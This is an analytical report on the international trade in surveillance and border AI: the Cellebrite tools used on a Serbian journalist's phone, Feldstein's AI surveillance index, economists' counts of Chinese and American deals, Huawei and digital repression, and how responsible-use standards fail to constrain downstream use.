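# How border and surveillance AI spreads from democracies to authoritarian states

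## What is sold, who sells it and by which routes it travels

Police forces, border guards and intelligence services in many countries rely on surveillance technology made by foreign companies. It includes facial recognition cameras, fingerprint and iris databases, border patrol drones, tools that copy a phone's contents, and software that takes over a phone remotely. Some of these products contain surveillance AI, meaning software that automatically identifies, tracks or profiles people from images, biometric data or communications. Others collect the data such software uses. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, observed that many states have adopted the technology but few have leading companies that produce it. The rest import it or receive it as a gift.

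Much of the industry is based in democracies. Their governments, and some of the companies, have limited what buyers may do with the products through laws, export licence conditions, contract terms and public pledges. Any of these can be called a "responsible-use standard". Each is meant to influence what the end user, the agency that finally operates the equipment, does with it after delivery. Whatever that agency does with the equipment, declared or not, is downstream use.

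### One tool, from Israel to a Serbian police station

The Israeli company Cellebrite makes UFED, a tool that unlocks seized phones and copies their contents. *A Digital Prison* (Amnesty International, 2024) traces how it reached Serbia's interior ministry. In December 2017 Norway's foreign ministry signed an agreement with the United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS), a UN body that buys goods and runs projects for donors. Norway wanted to help the Serbian police fight organised crime and help Serbia meet the conditions for joining the EU. UNOPS drew up the specifications and held an international tender.

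In August 2018 the Norwegian embassy in Belgrade stopped the delivery. Its deputy head wrote that Norway could not support projects that raised the risk of sensitive data reaching the wrong hands. UNOPS later told Amnesty International that the embassy was worried about information and cyber security at the ministry, so it seems to have feared leaks from the police more than abuse by them. The ministry promised to cooperate on information security, the embassy lifted its hold in April 2019, and UNOPS handed over the equipment on 21 June. The project was also meant to train and license 30 forensic staff, but the ministry asked to cancel that part. Amnesty International could not establish whether anyone had carried out a human rights impact assessment, a study done before a project or sale to identify how it could harm people's rights and how to prevent that harm.

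On 21 February 2024 police took Slaviša Milanov, a local journalist, to a station after a traffic stop. He switched off his phone and left it at the reception at about 11:10. Amnesty International's technicians later found traces, dating from 11:31, of a Cellebrite exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in the phone's software. By 11:53 the police appear to have had his unlock code. At 12:40 spyware that Amnesty named NoviSpy was running on the phone and trying to contact a server. Nobody had asked Milanov for the code or given him a legal basis for a search.

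These traces identify the maker's product but not the individual unit, so they don't show whether the kit that Norway paid for opened Milanov's phone. The gift may not have been Serbia's first Cellebrite tool. Reporters at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty found a 2015 offer to renew a Cellebrite licence for the Serbian secret service, according to A2 CNN's *Serbian secret service has been using suspicious surveillance software for 10 years* (2025). The Norwegian project records indicate, however, that the donation was essential to setting up phone forensics at the interior ministry, a different agency.

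Cellebrite responded in February 2025 with a statement, quoted by Amnesty International, that it found it appropriate "to stop the use of our products by the relevant customers". *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*, by the digital rights group SHARE Foundation, reports that Serbia's interior ministry renewed more than 30 Cellebrite licences two months later through a Belgrade company, MRG Import-Export. The phrase "relevant customers" does not specify which agencies Cellebrite meant, so the renewal does not by itself prove that the company broke its promise, but it does prove that the police could still buy its products.

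### Six families of technology

**Facial recognition** software converts the features of a face in an ordinary picture into a mathematical formula, or faceprint, and compares it with others. One-to-one matching checks a single identity, for example whether the traveller at the gate is the person in the passport. One-to-many matching compares a faceprint with a whole gallery, which lets an operator put a name to a stranger in a crowd. What an operator can do with it depends heavily on which faces are in the gallery, and therefore on who chooses them. The matching is AI, while the camera only supplies images. Police often acquire both as part of a "safe city" package, which combines cameras, analysis software and a police control room, usually under one contract.

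**Biometric systems** pair a database of faces, fingerprints or irises with AI software that matches people against it. Mixed Migration Centre's *AI, surveillance and the privatisation of migration management* reports that in refugee camps, the UN refugee agency registers people biometrically in Kenya and Uganda and uses iris scans to manage aid distribution in Jordan. In the Gulf states, the same kind of technology is used to monitor migrant workers, enforce curfews and restrict access to services. Irises and fingerprints change little over a lifetime, so a police force that obtained the records an aid agency made to prevent fraud could use them just as well.

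**Border towers and drones** carry cameras and other sensors. The simplest ones send pictures for a guard to watch. Others add detection software, which is the AI part of the system. It picks out a person or a vehicle and raises an alarm, so a few guards can cover a long stretch of land or sea. The United States uses AI towers on its border with Mexico, and Israeli drones patrol the Mediterranean.

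**Phone extraction** requires physical access to the phone. The operator connects it to a tool that uses flaws in the operating system to get past the lock. Copying everything may take only an hour, depending on the phone's model and settings, according to *EU and UK spent millions on Israeli phone cracking tech despite risks* (2026), by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Extraction doesn't need AI, which is used afterwards in programs such as Cellebrite's Pathfinder. Pathfinder combines data from several people's phones and can show an investigator how members of a protest movement are connected, or which sources a journalist talks to.

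**Interception** systems copy calls, emails and messages as they pass through a telephone or internet network. Libya's security agents under Muammar Gaddafi spied on journalists with equipment from the French company Amesys, and Bahrain's authorities probably used technology from the German company Trovicor to read activists' emails and texts. Capturing the traffic doesn't require AI, but the software that transcribes, translates or ranks it may use a good deal of AI, because no agency has enough staff to listen to everything.

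**Spyware** secretly takes over a phone or computer, usually from a distance. It reads messages on the device itself, where encryption no longer protects them, and can switch on the microphone and camera. SHARE Foundation found at least 14 targets in Serbia in 2026. Its account, *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (EDRi, 2026), describes two methods of infection. Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, reached a student's iPhone through a flaw in the messaging application, without the owner clicking anything. Installing a new version of NoviSpy required physical access to the phone, and police had earlier confiscated one of the phones that carried it. Spyware, too, mostly collects data and leaves the analysis to other programs.

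The distinction between AI and the tools that supply its data matters for regulation, because a rule that covers only AI would apply to the face-matching program but not to the device that opened Milanov's phone.

### Five routes

In *Challenging the Drivers of Surveillance*, the London campaign group Privacy International lists five ways powerful states spread surveillance to other countries: they equip foreign agencies, train them, finance them, ease exports by their own industry, and promote laws that permit surveillance. Training and legislation leave no product that can be counted. The equipment itself travels mainly by five routes.

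In a *direct sale*, the maker contracts with the foreign agency, sometimes under an export licence from its own government. Bulgaria, an EU member, licensed the export of intrusion software, interception systems or both to authorities in Azerbaijan (Human Rights Watch, *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators*, 2026). In a *sale through a reseller in a third country*, a firm in that country sells the maker's product to the foreign agency. The Serbian firm MRG Import-Export supplies the police at home and also delivers the Israeli tools to police in Bosnia and Herzegovina and in Montenegro.

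The Norwegian case was an *aid project*. Similarly, Montenegro's police obtained UFED with support from the local mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and EU funds paid for Cellebrite systems in Moldova, where Statewatch pointed to documented police abuses. In *border externalisation*, a state or the EU pays or equips another state to stop migrants before they reach the funder's border. This can look like aid on paper, but the equipment is meant to solve the funder's problem rather than the recipient's.

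A *state-financed package* comes with a loan. Chinese state banks such as the China Development Bank often finance smart city projects and require Chinese suppliers, according to *China's Smart Cities in Africa* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Eleven African countries have spent at least $2 billion on these packages, according to an Institute of Development Studies estimate reported in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026).

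The routes differ in who pays, and also in who has a chance to say no.

| Route | Who pays | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | The buying government | The maker; its government, where the export needs a licence |
| Reseller in a third country | The buying government | The maker, if it controls its resellers; licensing offices in either country |
| Aid project | A donor government or international body | The donor and the agency that buys on its behalf |
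| Border externalisation | The EU or a state that wants fewer arrivals | The funder |
| State-financed package | The buying government, with a loan from the seller's state | The lending state and its companies |

The route a product takes can change over time. Serbia's interior ministry got its tool through Norwegian aid and later renewed it through a commercial reseller, so Norway had no say over the renewals.

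### Who counts as a democracy

The most widely used classification comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks thousands of country experts to score political institutions. An electoral democracy has free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, parties that can compete, and enough freedom of speech, media and association for a reasonably level contest. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections but fall below the democratic threshold, and closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections.

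*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Re: Russia gives the finer split as 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies. Some trade research instead uses the Polity scale and groups every country below its cut-off for a full democracy as "autocracies and weak democracies". These groupings differ, so a share of exports "to autocracies" on one index cannot be compared with a share on the other without a conversion.

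Sources disagree about which countries count as democracies. *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*, from bne IntelliNews, reports that V-Dem classes Serbia as an electoral autocracy, along with Russia and Hungary, an EU member. NSO Group, answering Amnesty International about Pegasus, called Serbia a "significantly democratic and free country". Sellers have an obvious interest in describing a country as democratic. A country's classification can also change after surveillance equipment is installed. The United States lost its place among the liberal democracies in 2025. In Myanmar, whose capital uses 335 Huawei cameras, the military removed protections against warrantless surveillance, search and seizure after it returned to power. An exporter that checks the regime only at the time of sale can't know what kind of regime will operate the cameras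 five years later.

Both democracies and authoritarian states supply autocrats with surveillance technology. Peterson and Hoffman call China arguably the leading exporter of comprehensive AI surveillance systems, through companies such as Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua. Russia has its own facial recognition makers, including NtechLab and VisionLabs. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) treats authoritarian governments as builders of the market. Supply chains also cross between democracies and authoritarian states, since American companies provide much of the underlying hardware.

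Democracies are large buyers too. Statewatch found more than 150 public contracts for Cellebrite products in Europe since 2023, worth €69 million in total, and some of the uses resemble those in Serbia. Its report *From elite IDF units to European police* (2026) describes the German journalist Hendrik Torner, whose phone the Bavarian police searched after he covered a protest. A lawyer who supported his case said the police should have looked for a single message but instead profiled his political leanings. Torner could take the matter to court, and his appeal was pending before Germany's Constitutional Court in December 2026, whereas Milanov still did not know by late 2024 what the police had taken from his phone.

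A buyer's domestic law can also limit how it uses surveillance technology, even if the seller sets no limits. Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras with facial recognition in 2017. Peterson and Hoffman reported that the city did not use all the features because French law bans real-time facial recognition. Where the buyer has no such law, only the seller's standards limit use.

### When a standard constrains use

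A responsible-use standard constrains downstream use only if it covers the product and the route, leads to refusals, still applies after delivery, and carries a penalty. To test these conditions, suppose a company in a democracy makes face-matching software, and the interior ministry of an electoral autocracy, which also runs the riot police, orders it for detecting forged passports at the airport.

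Export controls can miss a transfer in two ways. The export list may name spyware and interception systems but omit face matching, so no official sees the order. A catch-all clause, which requires a licence for an unlisted product if it may serve repression, would close that gap. Or the list may name the software, but a ministry persuades a foreign donor to supply it under a passport project, and the donor's rules cover tenders but include little on police conduct. The Mixed Migration Centre similarly complains that the EU's AI Act sets no guardrails on exports, even for systems that the EU bans at home.

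A standard blocks a sale when the licensing office refuses the licence. If the office reads about the riot police, asks the ministry for an assurance and approves the sale after receiving one, the standard has produced only a written assurance. The Norwegian embassy's hold in 2018 ended in much this way. A low number of refusals does not always mean the office is lax, however, since companies may have dropped orders when they saw the rules. Telling these situations apart would require records of withdrawn applications or abandoned bids. If a refused ministry buys from a Chinese supplier instead, the refusal does not change what happens to demonstrators.

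Follow-up after delivery matters because a buyer's declared purpose may be genuine at first and change later. In the invented case, the software checks passports for a year, then the ministry connects it to street cameras and loads photographs from a demonstration. Nobody abroad will notice unless the company can inspect the logs or an outside auditor can visit. Even then, the company may be unable to stop the misuse unless it can switch off the software, because ending further sales does not affect copies the police already have. Citing a Citizen Lab investigation, *Russia used Cellebrite tech to hack prominent activist* (Krapiva and Oribhabor, 2026) reports that Russian authorities used a Cellebrite tool on the phone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov after the company said it had stopped sales to Russia.

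A penalty has to fall on someone who can change their behaviour. The company might pay a fine or lose its licence, or the ministry might lose support and updates. For phone-extraction tools, losing updates should hurt more over time, because phone makers fix the flaws the tools depend on. In October 2024, for example, the chip maker Qualcomm fixed a flaw that Amnesty International and Google had identified from a Serbian activist's phone. The invented ministry's passport software would become outdated more slowly, so a fine on the company would probably do more than cutting off support and updates. Neither penalty would be a real threat if a reseller in a neighbouring country could still renew the licence.

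## What counts of deals show about sellers and buyers

The Serbian records can't show how common such transfers are, or whether they go mostly to authoritarian states. To find out, researchers count deals reported in the news and in company announcements, because UN trade data has no product code for AI and customs statistics are therefore little help. The largest study of the trade grew out of an index that one man compiled with a few volunteers.

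### Feldstein's index

Steven Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, looked for surveillance AI in 176 countries. He and his helpers searched news articles, company documents, academic work and reports by campaign groups. They ranked major international newspapers first, national media second, and blog posts and other web articles third, and used the third tier only if several other sources backed it up. They included a country in the index if they could document a safe city, a facial recognition system or "smart policing", meaning software that analyses data to guide police work. They left out Belarus, Hungary, Angola and several others because the evidence was only anecdotal.

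In the 2019 report, Feldstein found surveillance AI in 75 of the 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei alone supplying 50, and American companies supplied 32. Such systems were more common in advanced democracies (51%) than in closed autocracies (37%) or the regimes in between (41%). In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein counted 97 countries after a 2022 update, and V-Dem classed 52 of them as liberal or electoral democracies. Part of the rise from 75 to 97 may come from a wider definition, since the later paper lists four kinds of system, including software that monitors social media, and the 2019 report listed three.

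The index records only whether a country uses AI surveillance, so a country with a few hundred cameras in one city counts the same as one that watches a whole region. Feldstein chose not to separate lawful from unlawful use because too much about it is secret. Secrecy probably also distorts the comparison between regimes. Journalists and councillors can find and publish police contracts more easily in a democracy than in a closed autocracy, so some of the 14-point gap may come from differences in reporting.

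The index had errors too. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the video surveillance research firm IPVM, checked the index's sources and found case studies from 2009 about simple network cameras with no AI, and a Canadian news story about shopping malls that Feldstein had counted as government use. It also reported that the Chinese camera maker Hikvision was selling AI cameras in nearly every country, far more widely than the index suggested, and that Huawei and IBM ranked high largely because they documented their projects well. Feldstein removed the items that IPVM had shown to be wrong. On Hikvision, he replied that he wanted to record large-scale government use, not every camera on sale. The index is therefore decent evidence that a government has some system of this kind, but weak evidence about which company sells the most.

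### From 1,300 sources to 1,636 deals

The April 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* describes how Beraja, Kao and two other economists built a trade database starting from Feldstein's bibliography. They wrote a program to collect the text of the index's 1,300 sources and used language software to identify the exporting country, the importing country, the company and the year. At least one research assistant then checked each source. Only 313 of the 1,300 described an actual deal.

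The researchers next searched the websites of every company in the index, and news about those companies, which added 15,351 sources and raised the total to 1,377 deals. Because an index about surveillance states might favour certain companies, they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI firms listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. The final count was 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had 250 and the United States 215. China also had the most smart city deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

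To find out how many deals the software missed, the researchers reread all 206 Google sources it had rejected and found only two real deals. This is a good test of the software, but it can't detect deals that nobody wrote about.

The paper usually describes its subject as facial recognition, but one of its examples is an Israeli sale of "digital intelligence" to Brazil's federal police, which seems to concern investigations more than cameras. It also counts sales to private companies, on the reasoning that local firms often buy on a government's behalf. Some of the 1,636 deals will have supplied only a bank or an airport, not the police.

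### Why compare cameras with robots?

China exports a lot of most things, so a long list of Chinese surveillance deals might only reflect the size of its economy. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by comparing surveillance AI with other frontier technologies. They took ten fields that the OECD had identified, such as robotics, drones and genomics, and matched them to 16 product codes in the UN trade data. The trade data are in dollars and the AI data are counts of announcements, so for the main analysis they recorded only whether one country had sold a given technology to another at all. They then estimated the probability of a sale between each pair of countries, controlling for the size of both economies and the distance between them.

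The economists draw three conclusions, about supply, demand and unrest. On supply, China is about as likely as other exporters to sell a given country other frontier technologies, but in surveillance AI it has an advantage of 47 percentage points. The United States is second, more than ten points behind. The economists attribute China's lead partly to subsidies and partly to demand from its own police. Companies that win police contracts in China gain access to large amounts of surveillance video for training their software, and the economists' earlier research found that these companies became more likely to export.

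On the demand side, they conclude that autocracies and weak democracies (countries that score below 7 on the Polity scale) are more likely to import surveillance AI, but this is true only relative to other frontier technologies. After adjustment for wealth and distance, such countries are 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other frontier technologies from a given seller. For surveillance AI the gap shrinks by 3.3 points, which leaves them about half a point less likely to import it. In absolute numbers, mature democracies buy far more surveillance AI.

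| Average number of deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From everyone else | 14.2 | 5.5 |

The averages cover the 100 largest economies. The last row, calculated from the others by subtraction, shows that autocracies and weak democracies made about 65% of their deals with countries other than China and the United States. Germany, Israel, Japan and France are all significant exporters, so a debate about only Chinese and American sales leaves out most of these deals.

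### Working through the tilt

The study's best-known finding is that China's sales of surveillance AI lean toward autocracies and weak democracies (an estimate of 0.222), while American sales don't (−0.015). To illustrate these numbers, suppose that each country sells the average frontier product to 98% of mature democracies, an invented figure. The rest of the example can be calculated from the study's other estimates.

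| Seller and buyer | Chance of selling another frontier product | Chance of selling surveillance AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| China to a mature democracy | 98.0% | 38.0% | −60.0 |
| China to an autocracy or weak democracy | 97.6% | 59.8% | −37.8 |
| United States to a mature democracy | 98.0% | 25.3% | −72.7 |
| United States to an autocracy or weak democracy | 97.7% | 23.5% | −74.2 |

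The chance falls in every row because surveillance AI is a narrower market than, say, electronics. For China it falls by 60 points where the buyer is a mature democracy and by only 37.8 where the buyer is not. The 0.222 is the difference between those two falls, 22.2 points. The same subtraction for the United States gives −1.5 points. Beraja and colleagues write of a "22% increase", but the figure is in percentage points. In this example the chance of a Chinese sale rises from 38% to almost 60%, an increase of more than half.

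The estimate for China is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a plausible range of about 2 to 42 points. The American range is −17 to +14, so a moderate lean in either direction is still possible. The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger. In a regression covering both, the Chinese tilt exceeded the American one by 32 points, with a standard error of 10. The authors also found that Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy.

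A country can sell to many autocracies and weak democracies without favoring them as buyers. In a 2024 article about the study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman wrote that about three-quarters of American deals went to mature democracies. The rest, some 50 deals, went to autocracies and weak democracies. China divided its deals about equally between the two groups.

According to Olvera (2024), in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, more than 70% of Huawei's safe city agreements between 2009 and 2018 were with countries that the American organisation Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free". This doesn't contradict the even split, because the figure covers only one company and one product and uses a different scale of freedom.

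### What announcements leave out

A database of announcements misses deals that nobody announced, so it may undercount American sales to dictators if companies keep them quiet. Beraja and colleagues reply that companies do publicise such deals, and they reproduce an American company's press release about Kuwait. They also repeated the comparison between China and other exporters excluding the United States and got nearly the same result.

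This protects the finding about China's lead. It protects the American figure of −0.015 less well, because hidden sales to autocracies would make American exports look more tilted toward democracies than they are. The counts also miss Chinese deals, since Huawei's contracts often include confidentiality clauses. Nobody knows which country has more hidden sales.

Counts of deals can also misattribute or miss sales made through resellers. If a Serbian firm supplies an Israeli phone-extraction tool to police in Montenegro, a researcher who finds an announcement might record Serbia as the exporter or not recognise the sale as an export. Aid projects have the same problem, because the donor and the maker are often in different countries.

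The dataset includes the contract value for only about 5% of deals, or roughly 75 of the 1,488 in the main sample. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest. Typical contracts are therefore similar in size, at least where companies disclosed a price. But medians don't show how large the biggest contracts are, and these may matter most. Nigeria alone has spent more than $470 million on AI surveillance, according to *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (Global Voices, 2026). A count of deals would give a contract worth a third of that the same weight as one for a single bridge.

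The same database allows a rough test of company pledges, one kind of responsible-use standard. Three of its 23 American companies had announced limits on sales: IBM by type of regime, Microsoft for police departments and Google for all governments. Microsoft was first, in 2018. The American tilt was −0.230 for deals up to 2017, a clear lean toward mature democracies, but only −0.015 for the whole period. If the pledges had reduced exports to autocracies, that lean should have grown after they were announced.

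The trade data show no sign that voluntary limits at a few large firms changed where American surveillance AI went. This doesn't prove that the pledges failed. The three companies may have kept their promises while the other 20 expanded, and the earlier estimate rests on a much smaller sample, since over half of the deals in the database date from after 2017.

### Unrest and the quality of elections

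The third conclusion concerns timing. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide, and compared it with each country's imports from China in the same year, the two years before and the two years after. They also tested whether elections deteriorated more between 2005–2007 and the end of the 2010s in countries that had imported surveillance AI during years of high unrest. Their election data came from NELDA, which records whether elections were fair and peaceful, whether the media were biased and whether observers could attend. They ran both analyses for American exports as well as Chinese ones.

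| Autocracies and weak democracies only | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Imports in a year of greater unrest | 0.097 (0.003 to 0.191) | 0.236 (−0.036 to 0.508) |
| Change in election quality after imports during unrest | −0.556 (−0.966 to −0.146) | −0.671 (−1.377 to 0.035) |

The brackets hold 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors. In the first row, which uses the version with all the control variables, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest goes with a chance of a Chinese deal that year that is 10 percentage points higher. The pattern does not appear in mature democracies or in imports of other frontier technology from China, but it does appear in imports of Chinese weapons.

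The study found no rise in imports before the unrest and takes this as a sign that unrest causes the purchases. The data fit that reading only loosely. They are annual, so they can't show whether a contract came before or after protests in the same year. Procurement is also slow. Norway's gift to the Serbian police took 18 months from agreement to delivery. If protests led governments to start buying, one might expect some of the deals to appear a year later, but the estimates for the following year are slightly negative. Perhaps the unrest speeds up talks that had already begun.

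The measure of unrest is also very broad, covering protests, assaults, mass violence, investigations, demands and sanctions. A government that buys cameras after a terrorist attack would look the same in this data as one that buys them after a demonstration. Feldstein considers security threats an important reason for such purchases, and names India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya as countries facing terrorism, insurgency or large refugee inflows. The timing is therefore good evidence that these governments buy under pressure, but it can't show whom they then watch.

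The second row is relevant to Olvera's report that weak democracies slid backwards whether their surveillance technology came from China or the United States. The paper supports this, though the American result is less certain. Election quality declines about as steeply with American imports as with Chinese ones, but there are few American deals of this kind, so the range is wide and just includes zero. It becomes much wider when some of the control variables are added. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman fairly describe the American result in their article as a similar pattern that they could estimate less precisely. The data give no reason to think that American equipment is safer in the hands of such governments.

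The row on unrest calls for the same caution. The paper reports no extra American imports in years of unrest, but its American estimate is larger than its Chinese one. The American estimate is just too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Beraja and colleagues don't think their data show that the equipment causes the decline. They call the imports and the erosion of elections joint outcomes of a regime's effort to gain more control, so the same government that harasses the opposition also orders the cameras. Two results in their appendix weaken even this association. When only smart city deals are counted, where the buyer is clearly a government, the Chinese estimate drops to −0.206 with a standard error of 0.240, so it could easily be zero. For the part of the index that measures whether elections were fair, the estimates range from −0.323 to 0.105, with standard errors of about 0.3.

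The paper also compares how often autocracies and weak democracies became consolidated democracies. Among those that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, 1 of 21 did, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported little. With so few cases, a gap that large would appear by chance in about one in five comparisons.

### Huawei and digital repression

Studies that follow a country after it receives the technology come closer to showing how buyers use it. The most thorough is *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by the political scientists Carter and Carter (2025). It uses records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion, to examine whether four kinds of digital repression changed afterwards: filtering the internet, shutting it down, monitoring social media and arresting people for what they post.

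A simple comparison between recipients and other countries would mislead, because recipients are on average poorer and more populous, and they get more Chinese aid. Carter and Carter therefore built an artificial comparison for each recipient. They modelled how repression developed in countries that received nothing from Huawei, fitted that model to at least five years of each recipient's record from before its first project, and projected it forward. Their estimate of Huawei's effect is the difference between this projection and what happened.

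In autocracies, filtering, shutdowns and monitoring all increased by 20 to 25% of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy. Arrests rose by about 10% of that gap. The increases began after a year or two and mostly persisted. In democracies, the changes were about 3% of the gap and went in both directions.

The scores come from V-Dem's country experts, who might assume that repression follows wherever China is active. Carter and Carter tested this by repeating the analysis with Chinese development aid, weapons and other finance. None of these had a similar effect, so the experts don't seem to give countries lower scores for dealing with China. The results also held with Freedom House ratings.

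This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the trade data, but it concerns a different product. About 90% of the money went to communications, mostly telephone and internet networks, and the authors could not tell which contracts included cameras or monitoring software. They also conclude that the effect is particular to Huawei, because they did not find it for the general spread of internet access, broadband and telephone lines. A fairer test would compare Huawei's customers with those of a Western network supplier, but they had no data on such sales.

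The split between democracies and autocracies in the Huawei records also depends on the unit of counting. Democracies received about 55% of the money, but without Indonesia, autocracies received nearly 70%. Much of that difference comes from a single $300 million credit to Indonesia's state telephone company in 2009. After allowing for population, income and earlier Chinese aid, Carter and Carter found no sign that Huawei favoured autocracies. Beraja and colleagues did find a tilt towards autocracies in surveillance AI. Both findings can be right, because all governments need telephone networks but not all want face matching.

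*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, is more sceptical. It combines event data from GDELT with trade statistics and data from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. It reports only limited support for the idea that protests decline after a country imports Chinese surveillance products, and suggests that they may even increase in the short term. It attributes fairly benign motives to the buyers.

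The short-term increase in protests is less surprising given Beraja and colleagues' finding that purchases and unrest occur in the same year. The thesis suggests that protests may follow a purchase, while Beraja and colleagues treat them as its cause. Annual figures make it hard to tell which explanation is right. Carter and Carter found no evidence that Huawei's projects provoked protests.

A purchase shows what a government wanted from surveillance technology, but not whether the government got it. The strongest evidence that the technology suppresses protest comes from inside China, where the economists' earlier study found that facial recognition had limited dissent, MIT News reports. China's police have large face databases, trained staff and courts that won't stop them, and importers may have none of these. In Lahore, Pakistan, the authorities installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime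 in the surrounding province then rose or stayed level for several years, Feldstein notes in his 2022 paper. People he spoke to in the Philippines called the government's Chinese equipment "security theater".

### Does the seller's nationality matter?

Since 2019, Feldstein has argued that the buyer matters more than the seller. In his view, the best guide to whether a government will use surveillance AI for repression is the quality of its governance, meaning whether it already violates human rights and whether it has courts and other independent bodies that can hold it to account. In his 2022 paper, he adds that governments tend to restrict political liberties before they abuse surveillance technology.

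The statistical studies support him on the main point. Elections did not deteriorate in mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI, and digital repression did not clearly increase in democracies that bought from Huawei. Carter and Carter also found that an active civil society, the rule of law and free media each seemed to protect people in democracies. Where these were weak, elected governments were more likely to shut down the internet and monitor social media.

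Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects. In 2018 its president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other parts of the government. Two years later prosecutors raided the presidential offices, several officials resigned and the president closed the unit, all without a supplier having to intervene.

Buyers also choose among suppliers. Feldstein reports that Saudi Arabia has used Huawei for safe cities, Japan's NEC for facial recognition cameras, and Britain's BAE for mass surveillance systems, including internet interception. A government with that many suppliers can replace one that refuses to sell. Demand also spreads between neighbours, because a state that sees a rival acquire cheap cameras may want its own.

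Some authors would go further and drop the contrast between regimes. *Surveillance Technology & the Global Decline in Democracy*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends focusing more on how and why a government uses the technology than on which authoritarian country it came from. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise defines its subject as authoritarian practices, whatever the formal type of regime. Israel's case supports this approach. V-Dem classed the country as a liberal democracy in 2021, when its army was combining facial recognition with smartphone and video surveillance to monitor Palestinians who were not among the voters that the classification describes.

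There is still a case for looking at the seller, though a weaker one. Chinese loans let governments such as Uganda's and Laos's buy systems they might not otherwise afford, so the seller's terms can determine whether a purchase happens. Chinese companies have also developed their products for a police force that wants to prevent protest. Beraja and colleagues think this may make the products more attractive to similar governments, but they could not confirm this with their data.

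If the buyer's institutions determine whether surveillance AI leads to repression, then a licensing office in a democracy should examine the importing country's courts and police at least as closely as the product, and an American, German or Israeli origin is no reassurance. No study has yet settled the question. Such a study would need to compare governments with similar institutions, some of which bought from democracies and some from China, and measure repression in both groups afterwards. Deal announcements alone can't support it, because only about 50 of the American deals in the database went to autocracies and weak democracies, and announcements don't show how buyers later used the equipment.

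## What contracts and leaked files show about Chinese exports and Western parts

A press release names the buyer and the seller. Contracts and companies' internal files also identify the maker of each part, the firm that installed it and sometimes the engineers who still run it. Researchers have such records for far fewer deals, but the records show that a system sold as Chinese can contain parts from several democracies.

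### How a safe city is sold

The package often starts with a loan from a Chinese state bank. The bank tends to insist on Chinese suppliers, so the choice of lender largely determines which cameras the city gets. A Korean or French company with a better camera would also have to arrange financing for the city. The borrowing government gets its control room now and repays the loan over years.

Next, a main contractor promises a finished system and brings in other firms to supply parts of it. According to Peterson and Hoffman, the contractor for ECU 911, Ecuador's public security system, was CEIEC, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, and Huawei provided the equipment. Huawei leads other projects itself. Peterson and Hoffman cite an Australian Strategic Policy Institute count of more than 100 places with Huawei's smart or safe city technology.

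The equipment comes in four layers. Cameras and scanners collect images, a network carries them, servers store them, and applications search them for a face or a number plate. Different companies may supply different layers. Huawei sold Myanmar's capital its cameras but denies developing their face and number-plate recognition, which alerts the authorities to people on a wanted list. Someone who read only the camera contract would therefore miss the recognition software.

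The contractor's engineers install the system and train the operators, and a maintenance agreement covers repairs and updates. This is a large part of the appeal for governments with few technicians. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that such governments find bundled finance and ready-to-use systems hard to resist, and that the systems are difficult to replace and easy to repurpose. Changing supplier would require new software and training, perhaps while the government is still repaying the first loan.

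Lock-in also makes a contract's price an unreliable measure of the total cost. Chinese companies in Latin America have offered equipment at a discount or for free, and a supplier can recover a discount later by charging for upgrades and repairs.

A contract of this kind doesn't record whose photographs the police load into the system. Peterson and Hoffman point out that the use of the data depends mostly on the aims of the operator and anyone else with access to it. The supplier may also have access, and a large leak from a Chinese company shows how.

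### The Geedge files

Geedge Networks, a Beijing company, sells governments equipment for filtering and monitoring the internet. Its founder, Fang Binxing, is nicknamed the "father of the Great Firewall", the system that censors China's internet. Fang was doing research at China Electronics Corporation, the parent of Ecuador's contractor, when he started Geedge in 2018. In a speech that Chinese media covered, he described the company as a way to sell Great Firewall technology under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. This account comes from Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a set of slides about its research on Pakistan.

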